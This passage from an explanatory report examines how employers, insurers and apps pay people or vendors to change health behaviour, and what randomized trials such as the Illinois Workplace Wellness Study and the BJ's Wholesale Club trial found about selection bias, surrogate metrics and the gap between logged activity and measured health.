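# Paying systems to change human behaviour and what randomized trials found

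## How payment for behaviour change works and how trials judge it

Employers, insurers and public health services pay to get people to walk more, stop smoking, attend screenings or take their medicine. Some of the money goes to the people themselves, as cash, vouchers or cheaper insurance. Some goes to companies that promise to change behaviour through programmes and apps, and some of these apps now use AI to choose what each user sees. The payers want better health and usually lower medical bills too. But health changes slowly and costs a lot to measure, so they mostly rely on a logged metric, which is a number that the programme or app itself records, such as steps, points or screenings completed.

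The British health and life insurer Vitality, for example, gives members on qualifying plans two small rewards for every week in which they earn 12 activity points. Under its terms of March 2026, a day of 7,000 steps earns 3 points, 10,000 steps earn 5 and 12,500 earn 8, up to a maximum of 8 points a day and 40 a week. A member who reaches 12 can choose rewards such as a half-price cinema ticket and a discounted coffee from the following Monday. Four days of 7,000 steps or two days of 12,500 are enough. A day of 6,900 steps earns nothing, and someone who walked 7,000 steps on most days before joining collects the rewards without changing anything. Although each reward is small, Vitality's *Rewards for keeping healthy. Fancy it?* puts the rewards and partner benefits returned to members in 2024 at £99 million.

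Between the voucher and the result the payer hopes for lies a chain of six links:

1. Payment: the cinema ticket or the coffee.
2. Action: the extra walk that the reward is supposed to prompt.
3. Logged metric: the steps that a phone or tracker counts, and the points that Vitality awards for them.
4. Actual behaviour: how active the member is over the whole week and year, with or without the device.
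5. Health outcome: a change in health itself, or in a clinical measure close to it such as blood pressure, which someone measures independently of the app.
6. Medical spending: what the member's care ends up costing.

Members earn points for recorded activity, and the record can overstate or understate what they did. A phone in somebody else's pocket records steps that the member never took. Members can also miss out on points for activity they did if the insurer doesn't accept their evidence. One Vitality member complained about missing points to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms. Vitality had restored points in the past when he sent evidence in the form it required, but it would not accept the format he used later. The ombudsman's investigator thought the insurer had nothing more to put right.

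Randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets a programme, have found that some programmes fail to change behaviour, some change it without improving health, and some succeed. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025) sent exercise messages to Fitbit users. Neither messages picked at random nor messages matched to a survey of each person's obstacles detectably raised step counts. At BJ's Wholesale Club, a US retailer, workers at sites with a wellness programme were about 8 percentage points more likely to report regular exercise after 18 months. Yet *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs*, a 2019 summary from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomized trials, reports no improvement in their health and no fall in their health care spending. Results for smoking are more encouraging, and actually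 quitting removes a major cause of disease. Cochrane's *Can rewards help people quit smoking*, which pools 39 trials with 18,303 participants, found that about 10 in 100 people offered rewards had quit at six months or later, compared with 7 in 100 without them.

### Who answers for which link

The member's reward in the voucher scheme depends only on points, not on any later results. The company running a programme has usually had to achieve even less to be paid. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a US body that evaluates digital health products, interviewed more than 50 employers, health plans, vendors and advisers about their contracts. Under the traditional contract, the purchaser pays a monthly fee for each participant, so enrolment alone brings in revenue (PHTI, 2026). Other contracts pay for "engagement", which can mean anything from downloading an app to completing three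 virtual visits with a care team.

Purchasers say they want more than that. Several told PHTI that they distrust figures they cannot check, and a benefits manager at Amtrak complained that vendors produce most return-on-investment analyses themselves, using assumptions that favour them. Even so, in a 2025 PHTI survey of 309 purchasing decision-makers, reported by TechTarget, 77% gave greater user engagement as a reason for spending more on digital health.

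Insurers also want to win and keep customers, and a reward scheme can help them do that even if it doesn't lower anyone's blood pressure. In *Time for more*, an article for the financial advisers who sell Vitality policies, Justin Garbutt recommends the 2026 rewards as a way to attract new clients and keep them engaged.

### Paying the person, paying the provider, training the software

Paying the person is the oldest and most common arrangement. Among US firms with more than 200 workers that offered health benefits in 2024, 79% had at least one wellness programme, according to KFF's *Health Screening and Health Promotion and Wellness Programs*, and a substantial share of these firms paid workers to take part or to finish. Activity-linked insurance such as Vitality's is another example. Some schemes pay for each task. Discovery's *Take control of your health journey with Personal Health Pathways*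 describes a programme for members of a South African medical scheme that pays up to R500 for a completed health action and R100 for an exercise action, with a limit of R10,000 per family a year. Other schemes give people money at the start and take some back if they fall short, on the idea that people work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain of the same size. Lai, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of behavioural economics‐based financial incentives and social feedback on glycaemic control*, credited adults newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes in Hong Kong with HK$1,000 (US$128), then deducted HK$40 for each week they missed a step target.

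Such payments are fairly effective at getting people to walk more. *Does a walking intervention work equally in low and high walkable areas?*, a 2026 study from Japan, cites a meta-analysis of 12 randomized trials in which financial incentives added 607 steps a day while the payments ran and 514 after they ended. These step counts don't show how much the extra walking improves health.

When the payer instead pays by results, the financial risk moves to the company that runs the programme. Some vendors now advertise that all of their fees depend on performance, and Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, is testing outcome payments. Many existing contracts use "clawback", in which the purchaser pays up front and recovers part of the money if the vendor misses a target. Purchasers told PHTI that these recoveries tend to turn into disputes and then into discounts on the next year's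 bill. PHTI prefers a smaller fee for meaningful engagement plus a second payment that the purchaser withholds until someone has verified the outcome. Payment by results also tempts vendors to recruit the people who are easiest to engage or most likely to improve.

Software can be trained without paying anyone. Programmers give a learning algorithm, or "optimizer", a number to raise, and it adjusts its choices according to what raised the number before. In the Google trial that Lee and colleagues ran, the software chose each day among 12 combinations of six message themes and two delivery times. It took the option with the highest predicted reward 70 to 80% of the time and otherwise picked one at random to keep learning. The reward was the change in a person's steps over the 24 hours after the message, relative to their usual count for the same kind of day. It was based only on logged steps,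 not on blood pressure, sleep or injuries.

Companies also combine these arrangements. Discovery's *What is Personal Health Pathways?* describes machine learning that selects and ranks the actions each member gets paid for, such as taking 2,500 steps on three days of the week, with rewards that vary by person. A November 2025 Vitality brochure describes a recommender, developed with Google, that estimates how much each action would improve a member's long-term health and how likely the member is to complete it. If the second estimate is how likely the member is to complete the action at all, rather than how much the prompt raises that likelihood, the recommender can give high scores to actions the member would have taken anyway.

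### What a trial measures

Random assignment means that chance alone decides who gets the programme. A researcher with 200 volunteers might toss a coin for each, offer vouchers for steps walked to those who get heads, and offer nothing to the rest. The second group is the control group, and its results show what would have happened without the offer.

Behaviour can change a lot without any intervention. Participants in the Google trial walked about 5,618 steps a day in the month before they enrolled. A month later, the control group, which received no messages, averaged 6,050. Enrolment began in February and was limited to people who walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day, so better weather and a return to normal after an unusually inactive month may both have contributed. A company that messaged everyone and compared their steps before and after would have wrongly credited its messages with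 about 430 extra steps a day. Lee and colleagues credit the software-chosen messages with only the increase beyond the control group's, which was 296 steps a day at one month.

Comparing keen users with indifferent ones is also misleading, because the two groups may already behave differently. *NudgeRank* (2024) describes a system that sent daily exercise prompts to 84,764 randomly chosen users of a health app. They walked 6.17% more than a group of similar users who got no prompts. Within the prompted group, people who opened three or more messages over the 12 weeks walked 4,445 steps a day, 78% more than the 2,491 walked by people who opened none. The prompts may have caused some of that gap, but active people are also more likely to open messages about activity, and we can't separate the two explanations by comparing openers with non-openers.

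For this reason, trialists compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not, whether or not they took it up. Suppose an employer offers a step programme to 1,000 workers chosen at random out of 2,000, and 400 of them join. If all 1,000 average 100 more steps a day than the other 1,000, the offer effect, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect, is 100 steps. Dividing it by the 40% who joined because of the offer gives a participation effect of 250 steps, provided the offer did nothing for those who stayed out. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the offer effect as the main analysis and an estimate for actual users as a check on it. The comparison protects less against bias when people drop out of the data. Lee and colleagues randomized 13,463 people and analysed the 7,711 who were eligible and had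 enough step records. More people withdrew from the control group than from the others, and people who stop wearing a tracker probably differ from people who keep it on.

A confidence interval is a range that expresses the uncertainty in an estimate from a limited number of people. If a trial were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals calculated from it would contain the true effect. In Hong Kong, Lai and colleagues estimated that the deposit scheme added 1,283 steps a day, with an interval from 694 to 1,871, which is strong evidence of some increase. For HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over two or three months, they estimated a fall of 0.95 mmol/mol, with an interval from a fall of 3.61 to a rise of 1.71. Because that range includes zero, the trial detected no change, though this does not show that there was none. The trial had 99 participants instead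 of the planned 261, but its interval still excludes the improvement of roughly 6.6 mmol/mol that it was designed to detect.

Testing many outcomes makes false positives more likely. By the usual convention, a result is "statistically significant" if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If a useless programme is tested on 20 unrelated outcomes, the probability that at least one passes is about 64%. Researchers usually guard against this by naming one main outcome in advance and setting a stricter threshold when they run several tests. In the Google trial, the conclusion depends on which result is emphasized. The main outcome was the change in steps at two months, for four comparisons between groups, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests. The 296-step gain at one month passed an ordinary test by a wide margin, but it was a secondary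 result.

A surrogate measure is a quick or cheap observation that stands in for the health outcome. A diabetes programme might report a single finger-prick glucose reading instead of a laboratory HbA1c, but one reading is a poor guide to blood sugar over the past three months, and PHTI advises purchasers against paying based on such readings. Step counts are also a surrogate. In Hong Kong, they rose by more than 1,200 a day with no detectable change in blood sugar.

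### Five ways to improve a metric without a benefit

Selection makes a programme look good because the people who join were already healthier or more active than those who don't. Gaming, or a change in how the system measures, raises the recorded number without increasing the behaviour. A real change can be too small or too brief to matter to anyone's health. Regression to the mean makes people chosen for an extreme reading appear to improve, because their next reading tends to be more ordinary even without treatment. Manipulation gets people to act by bypassing or weakening their reasoning, so the metric rises at the expense of their judgement.

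Random assignment solves only some of these problems. It prevents selection bias if the comparison includes everyone assigned, and it accounts for regression to the mean because the control group regresses too. Contracts that pay a vendor on before-and-after readings have no control group, and PHTI notes that a contract limited to sicker patients can be easier to fulfil partly because of regression to the mean. If a trial's outcome is steps, gamed steps count as an effect unless someone also measures health independently. Judging whether a gain is large and lasting enough requires measuring its size and following participants after the payments end. Manipulation is harder to detect by measurement. If a false warning frightens someone into walking more, neither a step count nor a blood test would reveal the cause.

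## Who joins a wellness programme

To find out how much of a wellness programme's apparent benefit comes from selection, a researcher needs records from before the programme began and a group that chance kept out of it. The Illinois Workplace Wellness Study had both. It ran at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign from 2016 to 2018, and the economists Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019) reported its main results in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*

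### The Illinois trial

In July 2016 the researchers offered 12,459 university employees a $30 gift card to complete a 15-minute online survey about their health and work. Over three weeks 4,834 people completed it, which enrolled them in the study. The researchers then offered 3,300 of them, chosen at random, a two-year wellness programme called iThrive. The other 1,534 were the control group and could not join.

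iThrive began with a free health screening on campus. A clinician measured each person's height, weight, waist and blood pressure and took a finger-prick blood sample to check cholesterol, triglycerides and glucose. A few days later came a health risk assessment, which is an online questionnaire about habits that affect health. People who completed both could then take up one activity each semester, such as a weight management class, tai chi or a telephone service for quitting tobacco. They could do all of this in paid working time. The university had previously offered no screenings, no risk assessments and no payments for taking part, so the trial tested the introduction of a whole programme.

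The rewards also varied at random. An employee could earn $0, $100 or $200 for completing the screening and risk assessment, and $25 or $75 for each activity. The maximum an employee could earn in the first year therefore ranged from $50 to $350. Of those offered the programme, 56% completed the screening and risk assessment, 27% finished an autumn activity and 22% finished a spring one. In the second year, when the rewards were smaller and some staff had left, 39% completed the risk assessment.

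Jones and colleagues tracked these people through insurance claims, payroll and sick leave records, card swipes at the campus gym, and the published results of a local running event with races from 5 km to a marathon. None of these data came from iThrive. The researchers publicly registered their main outcomes in advance, and a J-PAL researcher independently replicated the analysis.

### Joiners were cheaper and more active beforehand

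Joiners are defined here as people who completed the first screening and risk assessment. In the 13 months before the programme started, they averaged $433 a month in medical spending, while people who were offered the programme but did not join averaged $548, according to figures that Jones and colleagues presented in July 2019. The gap of about $115 a month, or $1,384 a year, is 24% of the offered group's average spending. It is statistically significant by the usual test (p = 0.027), but only marginally so after correction for the five spending measures that the researchers examined (p = 0.082).

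The differences in exercise are clearer. In the three years up to 2016, 15.7% of joiners entered the running event, compared with 6.8% of non-joiners. Joiners also used the campus gym on 7.7 days a year, compared with 5.6 for non-joiners.

Employees with no medical spending and employees with very high bills were both less likely to join the programme, so it did not simply attract the healthiest staff. Joiners were about 5 percentage points more likely than non-joiners to have had some medical spending, but less likely to have had bills above $2,338 a month. Their average spending was still lower because one bill of several thousand dollars changes an average much more than one bill of zero.

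The share of staff in the lowest-paid quarter was 6.9 percentage points smaller among joiners than among non-joiners, but the highest earners were also less likely to join, and average salaries barely differed. Joiners had taken slightly more sick leave beforehand (6.4 days a year against 5.8), and fewer of them worked more than 50 hours a week (14.7% against 20.5%). Perhaps people who work shorter hours can more easily fit in a tai chi class. Age seems to have mattered little. In *Outcomes Associated With Participation in the Illinois Workplace Wellness Study*, Payne, Kim and colleagues (2024) found no significant association between being over 50 and taking part.

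Some selection had already happened when people decided whether to answer the survey. The 7,625 employees who didn't enrol averaged $579 a month in medical spending before the study, compared with $506 in the control group and $465 in the group offered iThrive. Those who didn't enrol were also less likely to have entered a race. Randomly assigning the volunteers to groups didn't make them representative of everyone who received a postcard.

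Larger rewards might change who joins. The Employee Benefit Research Institute (EBRI), a US research body, studied a large employer that had increased its rewards for risk assessments and screenings. EBRI's *Financial Incentives and Workplace Wellness Program Participation* compared people who first took part before the change with those who first took part after it, and concluded that money seemed crucial in bringing in unhealthy workers. In NBER's *Illinois Workplace Wellness*, a summary of their results, the Illinois researchers reported that payment raised attendance "only to a point". Their programme offered rewards of up to a few hundred dollars, so a much more generous one could attract different people.

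### Separating selection from the programme's effect

Suppose an employer finds that joiners spend less on medical care than non-joiners during the first year of a programme. That gap is the sum of two quantities:

observed difference = participation effect + selection

The participation effect is what joiners spent minus what they would have spent without the programme. Selection is what joiners would have spent without the programme minus what non-joiners spent. An employer who compares joiners with non-joiners sees only the sum of the two. With a control group, researchers can estimate the participation effect and subtract it from that sum to find the selection.

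In the first 12 months, people offered iThrive averaged $580 a month in medical spending and the control group averaged $569, so the offer effect was about $11 a month. About 60% of the offered employees with insurance records had joined. Dividing $11 by 0.6 gives a participation effect of about $18 a month per joiner. Jones and colleagues, who give more weight to people with more months of insurance cover, estimate $17.70.

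Their more precise version also adjusts for people's characteristics before the trial, to reduce noise in the randomized comparison. It estimates that participating raised spending by $52.3 a month, with a standard error of $59.4. A standard error is how much an estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. Here the interval runs from a saving of about $64 a month to an increase of about $169. The trial provides no evidence that joining cut spending, although a modest saving remains possible.

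The researchers then did what an employer without a control group would have to do. Within the offered group they compared joiners with non-joiners, adjusting for the same kinds of characteristics. On this observational comparison joiners spent $103.8 a month less. Putting both estimates into the equation gives:

−$103.8 = +$52.3 + selection

selection = −$156.1

Even without iThrive, joiners would have spent roughly $156 a month less than apparently similar non-joiners. This figure is uncertain because both estimates used to calculate it are uncertain. If the true effect of participation was zero, selection explains the whole observed difference of $103.8 a month. Selection could be zero only if joining saved the full $103.8 a month, which is just outside even the 99% confidence interval of the randomized estimate.

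The table shows the same subtraction for other first-year outcomes that Jones and colleagues measured. Its last column is the observed difference with controls minus the participation effect.

| First-year outcome | Observed difference, no controls | Observed difference, with controls | Participation effect (randomized) | Selection left after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending, dollars a month | −137.3 | −103.8 | +52.3 | −156.1 |
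| Campus gym visits, days a year | +3.5 | +2.2 | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| Entered the running event, percentage points | +5.9 | +2.4 | −1.1 | +3.5 |
| Left the university, percentage points | −8.0 | −6.3 | −2.3 | −4.0 |

None of the four participation effects is statistically distinguishable from zero. For race entries, the observational estimate lies outside the randomized estimate's 99% confidence interval. The evidence is weaker for gym visits. Jones and colleagues write that the observational estimate of 2.16 visits falls just inside the randomized estimate's 95% confidence interval, but their reported standard error of 0.656 implies an upper limit of about 2.04, so the observational estimate seems to fall just outside.

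The candidate control variables were the outcome's value before the trial, age, sex, race, job type, salary, answers to the baseline survey on matters such as smoking, chronic illness and energy, and combinations of these. A statistical procedure called Lasso selected the ones that best predicted joining or the outcome. Few employers could gather this much data, yet adjusting for these variables reduced the apparent saving only from $137 a month to $104.

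Statistical controls can correct only for recorded differences. Suppose two employees have the same job, age, past bills and survey answers. One learns in August that she needs an operation, skips the screening and has large bills that autumn. The other stays healthy and attends the screening for the $100. Because their earlier records are the same, the second woman's lower spending looks like a benefit of the programme. The same problem arises when someone who has just decided to start running signs up for iThrive and a race in the same month. More detailed histories would help a little, but whether people join also depends on what is happening in their lives at the time.

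### What the offer changed

Jones and colleagues examined 42 outcomes after the first year and found no significant effect of the offer on 40 of them, including every measure of medical spending, the researchers' measures of productivity, gym visits, race entries and self-rated health. The other two effects remained significant after correction for multiple testing. People offered the programme were about 4 percentage points more likely to say they had ever had a health screening, and 5.7 points more likely to say that management gave priority to health and safety. The improved opinion of management faded after the first year.

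Because some benefits could take more than a year to appear, Jones and colleagues extended the administrative records to 30 months. By then 36% of staff in each group had been promoted. Those offered iThrive averaged 4.9 gym visits a year and the control group 5.3. Medical spending was $75 a month lower in the offered group, with a standard error of $58.5, but a few very large bills can shift such an average. When the researchers capped the top 1% of spending values, spending was $5.7 a month higher in the offered group, with a 95% interval from $33.8 lower to $45.1 higher.

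Health could improve without showing up in insurance claims or gym records, so Reif, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health*, invited both groups to screenings after 12 and 24 months. Clinicians found no significant differences in weight, waist size, blood pressure, cholesterol or glucose. At 24 months, average systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) was 122.3 in the group offered the programme and 122.4 in the control group. The 95% confidence interval excludes a reduction of more than about 1.5 points. There were also no significant differences in diagnoses of diabetes, hypertension or high cholesterol, or in visits to doctors' offices, hospitals or emergency departments.

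People's reports about their health and care did change. After 24 months, 92.2% of the group offered the programme said they had a primary care doctor, compared with 86.1% of the control group. The researchers found no significant increase in visits to primary care doctors, although having a regular doctor might eventually help catch a disease early.

Reif and colleagues also asked employees to estimate their own chances of being obese or having high cholesterol, high blood pressure or impaired glucose. Combined, the estimates were slightly more optimistic among employees offered the programme, by 0.07 standard deviations, though no single estimate differed significantly after correction. In 2018, employees offered the programme put their chance of high blood pressure at 29% on average, compared with 32% in the control group. Clinicians recorded readings of at least 130/80, a common threshold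 for hypertension, in about half of each group. An employer who surveyed staff about how healthy they felt could have mistaken this optimism for an improvement in health.

The programme did get people to attend screenings, and the habit lasted. The researchers randomly assigned new rewards each year, and in 2017 and 2018 they also invited the original control group to screenings, with its own random rewards. In *Incentives and Habit Formation in Health Screenings*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2024) found that a reward raised attendance in the same year by 12 to 28 percentage points. Completing a first screening because of a reward then made people 32 to 36 percentage points more likely to attend in each later year studied. This pattern held even when people were offered a new and different reward, so they weren't returning only because they wrongly assumed that last year's reward still applied.

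A second screening, by contrast, had no detectable further effect on attendance at the third. The first visit may have taught people where to go and what to expect. In a revised version of the paper, *How Do Habits Form?*, the researchers add that observational estimates imply the opposite. This is probably selection again, because people who attend twice by choice tend to like screenings, so it looks as if their second visit strengthened the habit.

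iThrive produced a lasting increase in completed screenings, so a payer that counts them would consider it a success. But the staff who attended the extra screenings were no healthier on any clinical measure two years after the programme began.

### The promised $3.27 for every dollar

These results contradict a well-known estimate from *Workplace Wellness Programs Can Generate Savings*, a 2010 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Katherine Baicker, David Cutler and Zirui Song. They calculated that for every dollar spent on wellness programmes, medical costs fell by $3.27 and the costs of absence by $2.73.

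To compare their results with these figures, Jones and colleagues calculated the largest return consistent with their data. The first year of iThrive cost $271 per joiner, or $152 for each person offered the programme. At the most favourable end of the 99% confidence interval, the offer reduced medical spending by $396 a year per person, or $2.61 for each dollar spent. The corresponding limit for savings from reduced absence is 60 cents. Both are below the 2010 averages, even though the cost figure leaves out paid time off and the fixed costs of running the programme. iThrive could still have broken even, because a medical saving of $1 for each dollar spent lies well within the interval, although the central estimate was that spending rose.

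Selection is an obvious explanation for the disagreement, because most earlier studies compared people who took part with people who didn't. iThrive had no detectable effect on spending, but an evaluator who treated the observational estimate of $103.8 a month as its effect would have concluded that it saved about $1,250 a year per participant. At a cost of $271, that would be a return of about $4.60 for every dollar spent.

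But selection can't explain all of the favourable results in earlier studies. Jones and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals exclude 94 of 112 earlier estimates of effects on medical spending and absence, including 21 of the 22 that came from randomized trials. Differences in the programmes or the workforces may explain those trials' more favourable results.

Another possibility is publication bias, where studies that find savings are more likely to be published. If journals and authors prefer significant results, published estimates tend to cluster just above the threshold for significance, with few just below it. Jones and colleagues looked for this pattern in the 40 earlier studies that reported standard errors. They estimated that a non-significant result was about 37% as likely to be published as a significant one. After they corrected for this, the average effect was still a reduction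 in costs, but it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.14).

Song and Baicker themselves later ran the BJ's Wholesale Club trial, which didn't find medical savings either.

### How an employer can profit from selection

A wellness programme can save an employer money without improving anyone's health if it attracts or keeps staff with low medical costs. US employers often pay most of the cost of their workers' health insurance, so workers with smaller medical bills are cheaper to employ. A discount on a fitness tracker or a paid fitness class is worth more to people who already exercise, and might help persuade them to take a job or stay in it.

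Jones and colleagues calculated that the Illinois programme, iThrive, would pay for itself if this shift raised the share of staff who resemble joiners by 4.3 percentage points, or about 530 of the university's 12,459 employees. About 39% of invited employees enrolled in the study and 56% of those offered iThrive joined it, so about 22% of staff would take part if the university offered it to everyone on similar terms. At $271 per participant, that would cost about $59 per employee across the whole workforce. A joiner's medical care cost $1,658 a year less than a non-joiner's during the programme. After subtracting the $271 for the joiner's own participation, the employer saves $1,387 a year each time someone who resembles a joiner replaces someone who doesn't. Dividing $59 by $1,387 gives the 4.3%.

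In a 2018 version of the paper, with only first-year results, Jones and colleagues suggested that differences in recruitment or retention might save employers money in this way. They later tested the retention part of the idea using thirty months of employment records. By then 20.4% of the employees in the study had left, and people offered iThrive were no more likely to have stayed than the control group. The 95% confidence interval excludes an improvement in retention of more than 2.4 percentage points, and the calculation requires 4.3.

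An employer without a control group would have drawn a different conclusion, because joiners were 8 percentage points less likely than non-joiners to leave within a year (6.3 points after adjustment). Some of that gap presumably arose because people who were planning to leave, or who left during the weeks of the screening, didn't complete it. Rewards of at most $350 a year also seem unlikely to keep many people in jobs that paid about $61,700 on average.

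The trial could not test whether a wellness programme changes who applies for a job, because everyone in the study already worked at the university. If a programme deters people with high medical costs from applying, the employer's saving only shifts the cost of their care to another employer, an insurer or the state.

### Who pays for the rewards

Selection also determines who gains within a workforce. Suppose an employer with 100 workers gives a $500 insurance discount to everyone who completes a screening, and 56 of them do. The discounts cost $28,000. If the employer recovers that money by raising everyone's insurance contribution by $280, the total cost of insurance stays the same, but each person who was screened ends up $220 better off and each of the other 44 ends up $280 worse off.

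At Illinois, the people who didn't join had higher medical bills on average and were more likely to be in the lowest-paid quarter of staff. Jones and colleagues infer from this that a scheme like the one above would tend to move money from sicker and poorer employees to healthier and better-paid ones, though some of the highest earners and some people with no medical bills would also lose money. iThrive itself didn't have this effect, because outside research funders paid for its rewards.

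US law allows employers to offer large wellness incentives. Jones and colleagues, describing the rules as of 2019, explain that the Affordable Care Act of 2010 raised the limit on "health-contingent" rewards from 20% to 30% of the cost of an employee's health coverage, and to 50% for programmes that help people give up tobacco. These rewards depend on a health-related result or activity. The average family insurance plan cost $18,764 in 2017, so a 30% reward or penalty could be worth about $5,600 a year. Most employers stayed far below that. Among firms with at least 200 workers, 13% offered incentives of more than $500 a year and 4% more than $1,000.

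Bigger rewards may persuade more of an employer's sicker staff to take part, but they also cost more for those who still stay away. EBRI's *Financial Incentives, Workplace Wellness Program Participation* suggests that incentives can draw more people in, and reports that participation in screenings rose by 55 percentage points when the employer added a financial incentive. How much a reward shifts costs depends on who still doesn't take part and where the employer finds the money.

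### How far the Illinois results reach

The trial took place at a single university, and only about 8.5% of the control group said in the first follow-up survey that they had never had a health screening. Screening therefore had limited scope to reveal unknown problems. A workforce with less access to medical care might benefit more.

Attendance at the follow-up screenings also fell. Reif and colleagues obtained clinical measurements from 2,004 of the 4,834 participants in 2017 and from 1,761, or 36%, in 2018. The proportion who came in 2018 was almost identical in the two groups, and those who came were similar at the start, so missing people probably did not create a false difference between the groups or hide a large one. But the clinical results cover only people who came to a screening. The insurance claims cover more people, about two-thirds of the participants, because they come from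 the university's most popular health plan and don't depend on attending a screening.

The control group received screenings, one part of the programme, in 2017 and 2018, which may have slightly reduced later differences between the groups. Contact between colleagues is a smaller concern, since only 3% of the control group said they had talked about iThrive with a co-worker, compared with 44% of those offered it.

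Some people can benefit from a programme even if its average effect is zero. Reif and colleagues looked for differences by sex, age, race, job type and salary and found few. After 12 months, the offer appeared to raise diabetes diagnoses more among men than among women, which might have meant that screening was catching undetected disease, but the difference was no longer significant at 24 months. Some confidence intervals are also too wide to rule out effects that would matter to a payer. The control group averaged 0.28 days with an emergency department visit per person over two years, and the data are compatible with a reduction of 0.1 days, or more than a third.

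The participation effect applies only to people who joined. The 44% who didn't complete the screening and risk assessment included a disproportionate share of the employees with the highest medical bills, and the trial can't show how the programme would have affected them.

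## When records improve and measured health does not

Assigning a programme by chance, as the Illinois researchers did, removes selection bias from the comparison, but whether the programme appears to work still depends on what researchers measure. In two large trials, one at a chain of American warehouse stores and one in an English city, each programme looked effective by one measure but not by another.

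### The trial at BJ's Wholesale Club

Zirui Song and Katherine Baicker, two of the three economists behind the $3.27 estimate, tested a wellness programme at BJ's, which runs about 200 stores along the US East Coast. BJ's staff earn much less than the university employees in Illinois. J-PAL's *Workplace Wellness Programs to Improve Employee Health Behaviors in the United States* puts their average pay at about $25,000 a year for full-time workers and $10,000 for part-timers. Song and Baicker randomized whole stores instead of individual workers. From January 2015 to June 2016, 20 stores with 4,037 employees had the programme and 140 stores with 28,937 employees did not.

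Dietitians from a commercial vendor, Wellness Workdays, ran eight modules on subjects such as nutrition, exercise and stress. Workers typically received a $25 gift card for completing a module. They completed an average of 1.3 modules.

After 18 months the researchers compared the stores on 80 outcomes, of which 29 came from surveys, 10 from clinical screenings, and 41 from insurance claims and employment records. The surveys and screenings took place at the 20 programme stores and 20 of the control stores, and roughly 35 to 45% of workers took part.

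In *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (2019), two of the 80 outcomes differed significantly between programme and control stores, and both were survey answers. At programme stores, 69.8% of respondents said they exercised regularly, compared with 61.9% at control stores, an adjusted difference of 8.3 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 12.8). The shares who said they were "actively managing" their weight were 69.2% and 54.7%, an adjusted difference of 13.6 points (7.1 to 20.2). Both differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers detected no change in blood pressure, cholesterol, body mass index, medical spending, absence or job performance.

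They then extended the trial to three years and 12 modules, comparing 25 stores that had the programme with 135 that did not. HealthPayerIntelligence's *Wellness Programs May Not Significantly Impact Healthcare Spending* reports that this phase covered more than 48,000 employees, just over 2,700 of whom answered surveys. Reported regular exercise was 5.9 points higher at programme stores, and reported weight management was 6.9 points higher. Clinical measures, spending and absence again showed no significant difference. Song and Baicker, quoted in MedCity News (2021), wrote that the results might "temper expectations" of large health or financial gains.

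### Why reported exercise rose and health did not

Workers may have over-reported. After months of encouragement from a dietitian, someone might start counting the walk from the car park as exercise, or give the answer that seems to be wanted. Random assignment can't remove this bias, because the programme itself causes it and the control stores had no dietitian. The weight question is especially vulnerable because "actively managing" describes an effort, so a worker could truthfully say yes without losing any weight.

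But reported sleep quality and food choices did not differ significantly, even though the modules covered nutrition. If workers were simply answering to make the programme look good, more of their answers should have changed. The researchers couldn't check the answers that did change because they had no independent record of exercise at both sets of stores.

The change in exercise could also be real but too small to show up in a screening. Suppose all of the extra 8.3% were new exercisers and exercise lowered each one's systolic blood pressure by 5 points. The average across the store would fall by 0.083 × 5, or about 0.4 points. A drop that small would have been undetectable even in the Illinois trial, whose results ruled out only average reductions of more than about 1.5 points.

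Randomizing stores makes small effects harder to detect, because people who work together tend to resemble each other. Statisticians allow for this with a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people measured at each store, and ρ is the share of the variation between people that comes from differences between stores. At BJ's about 80 workers per programme store answered the survey. If ρ were only 0.01, the design effect would be 1.79, and 1,600 respondents would carry about as much information as 900 people randomized individually.

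The third explanation is that health needed more time to improve. Baicker told KFF Health News that, on an optimistic reading, behaviour has to change before health can. The Harvard Gazette's *Weighing in on workplace wellness programs* (2019) also left open whether 18 months was long enough. Clinical measures still hadn't changed after three years, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because most workers did not get three years of the programme. *The Impact of Workplace Wellness on Health Care Spending* (Song and Baicker, 2020), the plan for the three-year analysis, gives an average of 118 employees per store at any one time, or about 19,000 people across 160 stores. More than 48,000 passed through the study, so many of them must have arrived late or left early. Five of the 25 programme stores also joined only in the second phase.

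High turnover is also a problem for the payer, because if the benefits take ten years to appear, most of the savings will go to somebody else.

### The case for changing a whole workplace

Defenders of wellness programmes can argue that trials like the one in Illinois miss the programmes' main benefit. If a programme changes what colleagues eat in the break room or do at lunchtime, people who never sign up may benefit too. In Illinois the two groups worked side by side, so a shift in office culture would have affected both, and the comparison would not have shown it. Song and Baicker randomized BJ's stores partly to capture such effects, and their programme included team activities and cooking demonstrations in shared spaces. J-PAL suggests that culture and peer effects may help explain why reported behaviour improved there.

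The participation figures are compatible with this. Over three years, 28.4% of employees at programme stores completed at least one module. If the programme affected only those employees, a 5.9-point rise in reported exercise across all workers at these stores implies a rise of about 21 points among them (5.9 ÷ 0.284). That seems large for modules that mostly lasted four to eight weeks. Some of the change may have spread to colleagues. Participants may also have been more likely than other workers to fill in the survey, which would inflate the store-wide figure.

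A new workplace culture can also change what people feel they ought to say. Workers who had never joined a module could still attend the screenings, so if the culture had made the whole store much healthier, the screening results should have shown it.

### Two answers from one app trial

Trackers seem to avoid self-report bias, because they count steps regardless of what the wearer believes. In 2023 England's Department of Health and Social Care tested an app called Better Health: Rewards in Wolverhampton. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, evaluated the scheme and describes how it worked in *Evaluation of a financial incentives scheme to support healthy eating* (Tagliaferri, Brown and colleagues, 2024).

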